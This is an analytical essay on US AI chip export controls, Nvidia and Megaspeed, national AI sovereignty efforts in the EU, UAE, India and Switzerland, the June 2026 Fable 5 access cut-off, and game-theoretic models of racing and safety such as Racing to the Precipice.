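The November rule exposed a fight inside the administration. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, called this unprecedented and took it as proof that Commerce had resisted to the end. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused Commerce of blocking action for months. Officials on both sides worked for a president who wanted to win the AI race, so their shared goal cannot explain why they disagreed.

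The press release contains both theories. In one sentence, officials promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to keep sensitive technology from being used against the United States. Those aims conflict when the buyer is in China, or in a country where Chinese companies rent computers, but not when the buyer is in France.

Congress was also moving towards denying China chips. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire expected Congress to pass three bills by the end of the year. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The H200 could still be sold case by case, since it is a generation older than Blackwell. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and would ban selling China a type of machine, made by the Dutch company ASML, that prints circuits onto silicon.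 The Chip Security Act aims to make smuggling harder by requiring a way to check where exported chips are.

### Huang's testimony

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang told the chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had not acknowledged this before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain and maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

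Huang presented selling chips abroad as a way to win. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told senators that "America must win the global AI competition" and that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country. He therefore supports spreading American chips widely, but with priority for the United States.

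Scott, a Republican, also wanted to win. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, he warned that "losing this race is not an option" but said it was not simply about market share. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with him about chips, though she wants much stricter regulation of AI at home. Politicians who would vote on opposite sides of a safety bill can therefore agree on denying China advanced chips.

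Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese technology companies. McGuire gives its history, drawing partly on the *New York Times*. In November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore entity. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash but soon obtained billions in financing and a large commitment from Alibaba. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

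Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Renting chips to Chinese companies is also different from smuggling them into China, and Morrison Foerster considers the government's claims about which earlier rentals broke the law open to challenge. But McGuire sees at least a massive compliance failure. The government had relied on Nvidia and its customers to investigate buyers, although both earned money from every sale.

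Senators asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, but Huang did not give them a number. Without that number, nobody can say how much of the policy of denying China chips took effect.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The controls have probably deprived Chinese developers of a great deal of compute, although some of the American advantage comes from higher spending on data centres. The best evidence that the controls hurt is that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about them in 2024, before the United States banned the H20.

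The effect on Chinese models is less clear. Avi Parrack estimated that a leading American developer does research 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one, which would widen the gap between them by nearly six months every year. But the UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber skills narrowed between 2025 and July 2026.

Chinese developers may have made up the difference with smuggled and rented chips, copied outputs from American models, published research or better engineering, or Parrack's estimate may be wrong. Supporters of denial conclude that the controls need fewer loopholes, while critics conclude that they do not work. The size of the gap doesn't show which side is right, because nobody knows how large it would have been if China could have bought whatever chips it wanted. The November rule offers a better test. If it does stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad and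 their models still keep pace through 2027, the case for denial will be much weaker.

Some critics go further and argue that the controls made Chinese developers better. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers responded directly to the American rules by writing special code to cope with the chip's slow connections. But developers everywhere try to cut costs. Once DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies could use them too, on many more chips.

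The growth of China's chip industry is the strongest evidence for the theory of spread. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips led the country's market, and James judged that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia to win that market back. American controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Yet Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022, and it restricted the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Looser American rules might therefore have done less to keep China dependent on American chips than Huang suggests. The lead of Chinese-made chips is also weak evidence that Huawei can make enough chips, or make them well, because the two governments have mostly kept Nvidia out of the market. Supporters of denial think Huawei cannot do so without foreign equipment, which is why the MATCH Act targets ASML's machines.

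Estimates of chip smuggling vary too much to show whether it rescued Chinese developers. The roughly $3 billion of servers missing from Malaysian export records would draw perhaps 0.1 gigawatts, far less than the 1.5 gigawatts in the higher estimate. Either most of the smuggling took other routes or one of the figures is very wrong.

### Do the controls make AI safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a comfortable lead because the leader could use part of it to work on safety. Export controls might provide that lead, but they govern who may buy or use chips, not how the leader uses the extra time. An American company with all the chips it wants has no duty under them to test a model for longer. The Trump administration tightened the controls in November 2026 while still trying to override state AI laws, so it was not treating the extra time as room for regulation.

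Competition between American companies makes it harder to use the time that a lead over China provides. A developer might be nine months ahead of its best Chinese rival but only two weeks ahead of another laboratory in San Francisco. If it stops for three months to study a dangerous capability, it loses its lead to the other laboratory, even though the United States stays ahead of China. Denying chips to China doesn't solve this problem unless the government also requires all American developers to wait.

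The controls do more for safety by showing governments who has large amounts of compute. To sell H200s to China, an exporter has to list certain remote users, including Chinese ones, and the buyer has to screen its customers. Under the November rule, data centres have to investigate who owns the companies that rent from them. Officials designed these checks to catch Chinese companies, but a government that wanted to supervise dangerous training runs would need much of the same information. If the Chip Security Act makes exported chips easier to locate, it could also help inspectors verify an international limit on training. None of this would cover Huawei's chips, so an American tracking system would miss more of China's compute as China came to rely on them.

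The diffusion rule would have gone further by covering model weights as well as chips. Commerce formally repealed the rule in November 2026, removing the special export category for weights in the same document that tightened the controls on chips.

The United States could also use chips as a bargaining tool, offering to relax its controls if China accepted safety tests or limits on training. Supporters of denial can argue that China will concede more for chips it cannot otherwise get. Supporters of spread can argue that a threat to cut off supplies works only if China still depends on them. But when Washington relaxed the controls, it asked for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales and 25% from H200 sales, and for protection for American customers. It did not ask the Chinese government for any commitment on AI safety. The AI Overwatch Act would make such a bargain harder for at least 18 months,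 because a president could not offer Blackwell chips. McGuire sees this rigidity as an advantage because it prevents "backsliding".

Controls could make an agreement less likely if they convince Beijing that American concern about safety is a means of containment. Chinese officials can point to the November rule as evidence, since American officials wrote in it that they meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. Amodei and others who warn about dangerous AI also want to keep chips from China, so a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether their main aim is safety or containment.

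But this suspicion is hard to measure. When Congress took up the three chip bills in July 2026, Beijing objected on trade grounds, denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has also kept its own security assessments for AI services throughout the dispute, so American controls have not persuaded its government that all AI regulation is a trick. The controls are more likely to have damaged trust in proposals that would freeze the American lead, such as a joint limit on training while China has far fewer chips.

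## What do other countries want from AI sovereignty, and what does it do to safety?

Most governments worry that their hospitals, companies and ministries will come to depend on AI that the United States or China can cut off. They use the term "AI sovereignty" for protection against this. They are not trying to beat the United States and China, and could not. A country can have sovereignty over some layers of the technology but not others.

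| Layer | What a country can realistically control | What usually stays in foreign hands |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and data centres | Land, electricity, planning permission and physical security | The machines inside the building |
| Chips | How many to buy and who may use them | Design (mostly American) and manufacture (mostly Taiwanese) |
| Models | Open-weight models, and modest models trained at home | The best closed models, which run on their developers' servers |
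| Data | Public records, health data and recordings in local languages | Data that foreign cloud companies hold |
| Law | Rules for any AI used in the country | Whether a foreign company obeys or leaves |

Storing data within a country does not necessarily keep it out of a foreign government's reach. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. When a French senator asked in June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France said he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French consent.

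The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off takes effect. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours. If a chipmaker stops selling to a buyer, the buyer's existing chips still work for years, though they fall further behind newer ones.

### Two approaches in one country

The United Arab Emirates has trained its own model on a foreign cloud and hosted American chips at home. Starting in December 2022, Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute trained its Falcon-40B model on Amazon's cloud, using 384 Nvidia chips for about two months. It then published the weights. In May 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it.

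If the United States stopped cooperating, the Emiratis would still have Falcon, since copies exist all over the world, but they could not rent Amazon's chips to train its successor. They would keep Stargate's building, power supply and chips, but would lose OpenAI's models at once and probably Oracle's help in running the site. With enough skilled engineers, they could load open-weight models onto the chips and carry on. So the two approaches complement each other, because chips and a model that nobody can withdraw are of little use separately.

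The American government still decides how many American chips the Emirates gets. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements. Two months earlier, while the Emirates was waiting for American chips, G42 and an Abu Dhabi university had released K2 Think, an open-weight reasoning model they built on Qwen 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

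### Europe's 15%

The European Union wants far more computing power and frontier models of its own. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), the European Commission invited bids in July 2026 for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training AI. It wants them running by mid-2028 and hopes to attract up to €30 billion for the project. After a summit in Dublin that November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion.

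EconoTimes' *Von der Leyen Cites at Least €500 Billion Computing Investment Need* (2026) notes that the €500 billion is a stated need, not an adopted funding goal. The money would pay for computing power and European frontier models, and von der Leyen expects it to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026). Most of it would be private investment, which the Commission can encourage but not require.

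The target is to triple Europe's share of the world's AI compute to 15% by 2030. Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, puts Europe's present share at under 5%, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Europe would have to much more than triple its compute, because other countries are adding compute too. If the world's AI compute doubled every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it would grow 16-fold, and Europe's would have to grow 48-fold. American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, so seven gigafactories would not get Europe near 15%.

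The gigafactories would give Europeans control over who uses the computers, but most of the chips would probably still be Nvidia's. Europe's one strong position in the chip supply chain is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. American and Taiwanese companies cannot do without those machines. But withholding them would soon reduce Europe's own supply of chips, so control over them is more useful for deterring a cut-off than for surviving one.

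European governments also disagree about how much independence they want. Von der Leyen warned that if Europe relies on foreign AI, "our progress will be at the mercy of others". Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, wants Europe to stay open to "trusted partners", according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026). Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, still described a race, but he predicted that the winner would be the society "best at putting AI to work in a responsible way", regardless of who had the most powerful model.

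### India and Switzerland

India's government has concentrated on making computing power cheap for Indian companies and researchers. In March 2024, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years and a plan for at least 10,000 AI chips. By late 2025, the government reported more than 38,000. Private companies own the chips and the state subsidises them, so users pay about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. The government also chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to train a model from scratch for Indian languages.

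Nearly all of those chips are foreign designs. India's strengths are its engineers, its huge market and its data in languages that American developers have served badly. But it also wants the best foreign models. At the June 2026 summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American AI.

Switzerland shows how much a small democracy can do alone. In September 2025, two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model. They trained it in Lugano on a publicly owned supercomputer with Nvidia chips. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the training data contained 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words) in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the training methods as well as the weights, and excluded websites whose owners had opted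 out of AI training.

Apertus is far from the frontier. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six calculations per parameter per token, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ for Apertus. California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶, roughly 16 times as many. The Swiss have a model that they fully understand and that nobody can take from them, but a company that wants the most capable AI will still buy it from abroad.

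### Sovereignty for sale

American officials say countries can have both sovereignty and the best AI if they buy American. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the American AI stack. William Kimmitt, the department's trade chief, justified this in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) by saying that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

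The US Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out rules for companies to form a group that can supply hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. If officials approve the group's package, American diplomats can promote it abroad and the companies can get priority when they apply for export licences.

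By the end of June 2026, companies had submitted 78 applications to the US AI Export Program, three times as many as officials expected. *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes Commerce official David Fogel calling the programme "a race America has to win". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the department chose 33 groups for the programme, now renamed American SI Exports, with SI standing for "super intelligence".

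The offer that the White House's Michael Kratsios made in India has a reasonable argument behind it. A small country that spends its whole AI budget on a weak national model may have less control over its future than one that buys a good system, keeps its data at home and writes its own rules. Most countries already buy aircraft and medicines from abroad without feeling they have lost their independence.

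But the programme's rules keep most of the package American. Officials normally expect at least 51% of the hardware's value to come from the United States, and an American owner must control any closed model. Officials can make exceptions for a foreign "National Champion", but only in packages for its own country. A French developer's closed model could therefore be part of a package for France but not for Germany. The rules also exclude open-weight models from Chinese developers, but they don't specify how officials would treat a model like K2 Think, which an Emirati team built on a Chinese one.

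Officials judge packages on compliance with the AI exports programme's rules, American policy goals, national security and cybersecurity, but not on whether a buyer could keep the system running if the US government withdrew its support. Approval does not guarantee an export licence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry instead that the government will approve deals the industry would have made anyway, in which case the programme would do little to change who depends on whom.

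### The June 2026 cut-off

Critics of the American offer had long warned that whoever supplies a country's AI can also cut it off. The American government showed how on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a less restricted version for cybersecurity. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

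The reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the jailbreak and promised closer cooperation with the government.

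Allied governments were angry about the US restrictions on Anthropic's models. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman who objected to measures that were "discriminatory against partners".

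The episode is weaker evidence of American coercion than the phrase "kill switch" suggests. The US government demanded nothing from its allies, American customers lost access too, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. But the security order applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian spy, and American organisations began to regain access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, before foreign ones did. Servers in Britain would not have helped, because the order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. This is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's promise to foreign buyers that "it's yours".

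The government is still interested in who gets new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, CNBC's sources said officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models, though a White House official denied that the White House approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

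Using this power harms the United States too. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) notes that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling their best models worldwide. A long cut-off would also send customers to China, which the export programme is meant to prevent. American officials therefore have good reason to keep any cut-off of an ally short, but even a short one can do a lot of damage to a country that runs its hospitals or power grid on a single model.

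American suppliers can also cut off foreign customers because of rules made outside Washington. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week. The case involved email and office software rather than AI.

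### China's rival offer

Chinese leaders want self-reliance for China and offer other countries a different kind of independence. In Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and said China would share its experience and products with developing countries. The practical part of the offer is the open-weight models from companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. These models are only months behind the best American ones, and neither the Chinese nor the American government can withdraw a copy someone has already downloaded.

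Running such a model takes much less hardware than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, has about a trillion parameters, most of them stored in four bits each, so the weights take up roughly 600 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. A ministry could therefore run a capable model on a single server of its own, although it would need many more servers to serve a whole country.

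This gives a country control over the model but not over the chips, which are still usually American. The copy also falls behind unless it is updated. Measurements by the research organisation METR suggest that the length of the tasks the best models can do doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model that matched the best ones at its last update would, a year later, manage tasks less than a quarter as long as theirs. China may also restrict access to its models. NewsIreland.EU reports that Beijing has proposed export controls of its own, and European officials fear that both countries could cut off their access.

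Chinese models have safety problems too. The American testing centre CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American ones. Anyone who downloads a model can change its safeguards, which lets governments add their own but also lets criminals remove them. A foreign supplier cannot cut a government off from a model it has already downloaded, but this also means that nobody can recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Moonshot could not withdraw Kimi the way Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline in an evening.

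### More developers, more inspectors

There is so far more argument than evidence about whether sovereignty makes AI safer. Sovereignty programmes are only a few years old, and no published study seems to compare safety testing or accidents in countries with and without them. The few cases that exist mostly concern what governments have said or planned rather than harm prevented or caused.

The main worry is that every sovereign programme adds developers who might make mistakes, have their weights stolen or rush to catch up. The danger is small so far. Apertus used about a sixteenth of the compute that would bring it under California's law, and models of that size are unlikely to add catastrophic risks beyond those that better open-weight models have already created. The worry becomes more serious if Europe spends €500 billion and succeeds in building frontier models. Developers who are behind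 might then cut corners on safety, and the governments that had funded them would be reluctant to stop them.

Sovereignty could also weaken common rules, since a government that wants a national champion has a reason to regulate it lightly. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 favor responsible innovation over cautionary restraint, other things being equal. That same month, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. The Commission wanted to help European companies compete, but the technical standards they needed were also late, so the proposal is only partial evidence that concern about competitiveness weakened the rules.

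A government that understands AI can check what companies tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards of Fable 5, an American model, before its release. The institute got this role because of its skilled staff, even though Britain has no rival to Claude. Testing foreign models is therefore one of the cheaper kinds of sovereignty, and it can make AI safer for other countries too. But the institute's expertise did not get Britain an exemption in June.

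Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the AI Act. Developers have a reason to comply because they want European customers. But in August 2025, Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. If Europe has no other source of chips, its regulators might hesitate to fine an American developer. With more compute of its own, or a supplier it trusted, Europe could enforce its safety rules with less fear of retaliation. But it could also use that independence to ignore a sensible American or international rule.

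After the June order, Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for their research. Its announcement offered no comparable package to Britain, India or the EU. The United States could get these promises because it could stop the release, and no other country had that power over Anthropic. Macron tried to apply similar pressure by threatening to buy elsewhere, but there is no sign that this affected the American decision.

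Governments have so far spent much more on computing power than on people to test AI systems. India's AI mission budget gives 4,563 crore rupees to compute and about 20 crore to "Safe and Trusted AI", or roughly one rupee in every 500 of the total. An even split would make no sense because chips cost more than inspectors, and India has since set up a safety institute. But a government could increase a safety budget of that size tenfold and still buy almost as many chips.

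## What do models and experiments show about rivalry and caution?

AI developers may cut corners on safety to catch up with a rival or to stay ahead of one. Researchers study this with formal models of what self-interested players would do under stated assumptions, and with experiments and surveys. In most of the models, hostility between competitors makes them less careful. The experiments are weaker evidence, and they mostly study members of the public rather than officials or executives.

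### How a lead buys caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

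A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe victory. It ranges from 0, where the team does not care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability exceeds the rival's by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by dropping its own safety just below s − D, which gives it a payoff of about s − D. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The rival therefore undercuts the leader whenever s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. To stay in front, the leader has to keep its safety at or below D/e, so it chooses D/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

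If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader in the model chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If enmity doubles to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. Halving the lead instead would have the same effect. The model therefore supports Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that a country with a comfortable lead can be more cautious, but hostility can cancel that advantage even if the rival makes no technical progress.

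Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the rival's enmity affects this calculation. The leader can always win at a higher level of safety than the rival could, so it wants to win even if it feels no enmity toward the rival. An American speech about dominance would therefore make a leading American developer less careful only if it made Chinese developers more afraid of losing, or made the American developer believe they were.

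The nearest rival may also be American. With several rivals, the leader has to keep its safety level below the lowest D/e among them. Suppose a Chinese developer is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1, and an American one is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.25. If the Chinese developer were the only rival, the limit would be 0.3. The American developer lowers it to 0.2 because it is so close behind, even though it is much less hostile.

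### Misjudging the lead

The model assumes that the leader knows how far ahead it is, but we can extend it to a leader that misjudges its lead. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, but alarming reports convince the leader that it is only 0.1 ahead. It lowers its safety from 0.6 to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%. The leader still wins, but it would have won without the added risk.

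Complacency can also hurt the leader. If the same leader believes it is 0.5 ahead, it chooses complete safety, and the rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.7. In this example, the leader's expected payoff is 0.35, which is lower than the 0.6 it would get by judging its lead correctly but higher than the 0.2 it would get by being too alarmed.

At an enmity of 1, the order reverses. The alarmed leader gets 0.1, and the complacent one gets nothing, because it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster. People who think a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe therefore have a consistent reason to prefer exaggerated warnings to complacency. But even then, the false alarm raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%, and complacency raises it only to 80%.

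In the model, a team's lead is how much safety it could give up before its rival caught up. Most estimates put the American lead at three to nine months, and nobody has worked out how to convert months into that measure.

### What the competitors know

Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the danger changes with what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

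In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But one time in n, where n is the number of teams, the team would have won anyway, and lowering safety only adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1.

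If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses D/e as before. Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
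| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance, where teams don't know even their own capabilities, is always safest because no team can discover that it is in a close race. Whether hiding capabilities from each other makes teams safer depends on the enmity between them and on how much skill matters. Real developers cannot return to complete ignorance, because analysts publish new comparisons of their models every few weeks.

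Hiding capabilities looks worse when competitors can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. Restraint is harder to sustain if each company's latest progress stays hidden until it deploys a model, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a bigger lead before its competitor reacts.

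In this model, self-interested companies may hold back without any agreement. When the risk is low, they only race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and in between, either racing or holding back is possible. For example, suppose each company's profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then reduce their growth by 10 percentage points. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 10% a year, both companies do better by holding back.

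At intermediate levels of risk, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, so talk of a race could do the most damage there. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Three assumptions about the race

#### The winner takes all

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that only the first AI matters. In most markets, the company in second place still gets something, which makes losing less bad and so has the same effect as lower enmity. In the model, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose complete safety and still win as long as enmity is no more than 0.3.

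Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons for AI companies to hurry. They want the prize, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. He models three companies during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut that chance to about 4%.

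If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. That share depends on the order of removal because the two incentives reinforce each other. The average over both orders is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their compute into research. His calculation shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but not whether it is that strong.

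A more general result is that one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that when the same resources are divided among more companies, more of those resources go to speed and less to safety.

#### Safety costs speed

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each gain in safety reduces capability by the same amount. Sometimes that is roughly right, as when a company delays a release to run more tests. But customers also want reliable models, and some safety work makes a model more useful. The more safety and capability overlap, the less a developer gains by neglecting safety.

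In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that cheaper and better safety research can increase the danger from a risky technology. In their model, two states compete to deploy the technology. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a weaker but safer version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Making the powerful version safer also makes states more tempted to deploy it, just as a driver with better brakes may drive faster.

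In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy the powerful version if each deployment carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, both can hold back. A breakthrough that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make the race more dangerous overall, even though each deployment would be safer. Further improvements do reduce the overall risk, because both states are already deploying the most powerful version. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets readers explore the same problem for a hypothetical breakthrough in AI alignment.

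In Stafford and colleagues' model, a larger lead can make the race more dangerous, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* it always means more caution. A state that is behind but still capable may gamble on an unsafe technology if it hates the leader enough, and the danger falls if it catches up. A state that is hopelessly behind, or only moderately hostile, tends to wait. Holding China back could thus make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how far behind China ended up and how hostile it became. Greater hostility never reduces the risk in this model.

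*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain that a leading state may be able to offer a state that is behind. The state that is behind agrees to give up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the bargain holds depends on how far behind that state is.

#### Everyone shares the disaster

Losing control of a very powerful AI would probably hurt every country, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, but a failed medical AI or a leaked database might hurt only the company responsible. If a disaster left the rival unharmed and able to succeed later, the rival would have more reason to stay behind and let the leader take the risk. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could then choose a safety level of about 0.87 instead of 0.6.

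In a single race, competitors are more tempted to cut corners if a disaster would harm them all, because a careful loser would still suffer from the winner's mistakes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same shared danger gives companies a reason to hold back together, because each can see whether the other is holding back.

### Does going fast pay?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) objects that people confuse the claim that companies and countries are hurrying to build AI with the claim that hurrying is in their own interest. Chess champions could play chess furiously at a tournament that gave prizes only for checkers, but it would not help them win.

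Grace's title compares AI developers to cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates for fear that its enemies will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. It isn't wise for a city to bring in the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling hard. Grace cares about the distinction because people use the race to justify imposing enormous risks on others and giving up on persuading competitors to slow down.

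*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out when racing is the better choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races.

Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, while everyone gets 0 if nobody builds the AI. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, building it alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* therefore treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma when q is below 10% and as a stag hunt when it is higher.

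The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who thinks an agreement not to build would make sense only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. Ash's figure fits someone who thinks a disaster is about as bad as winning is good, because equal stakes put the threshold at exactly 50%. Much of the disagreement is about how bad extinction would be compared with how good victory would be, which no benchmark can settle.

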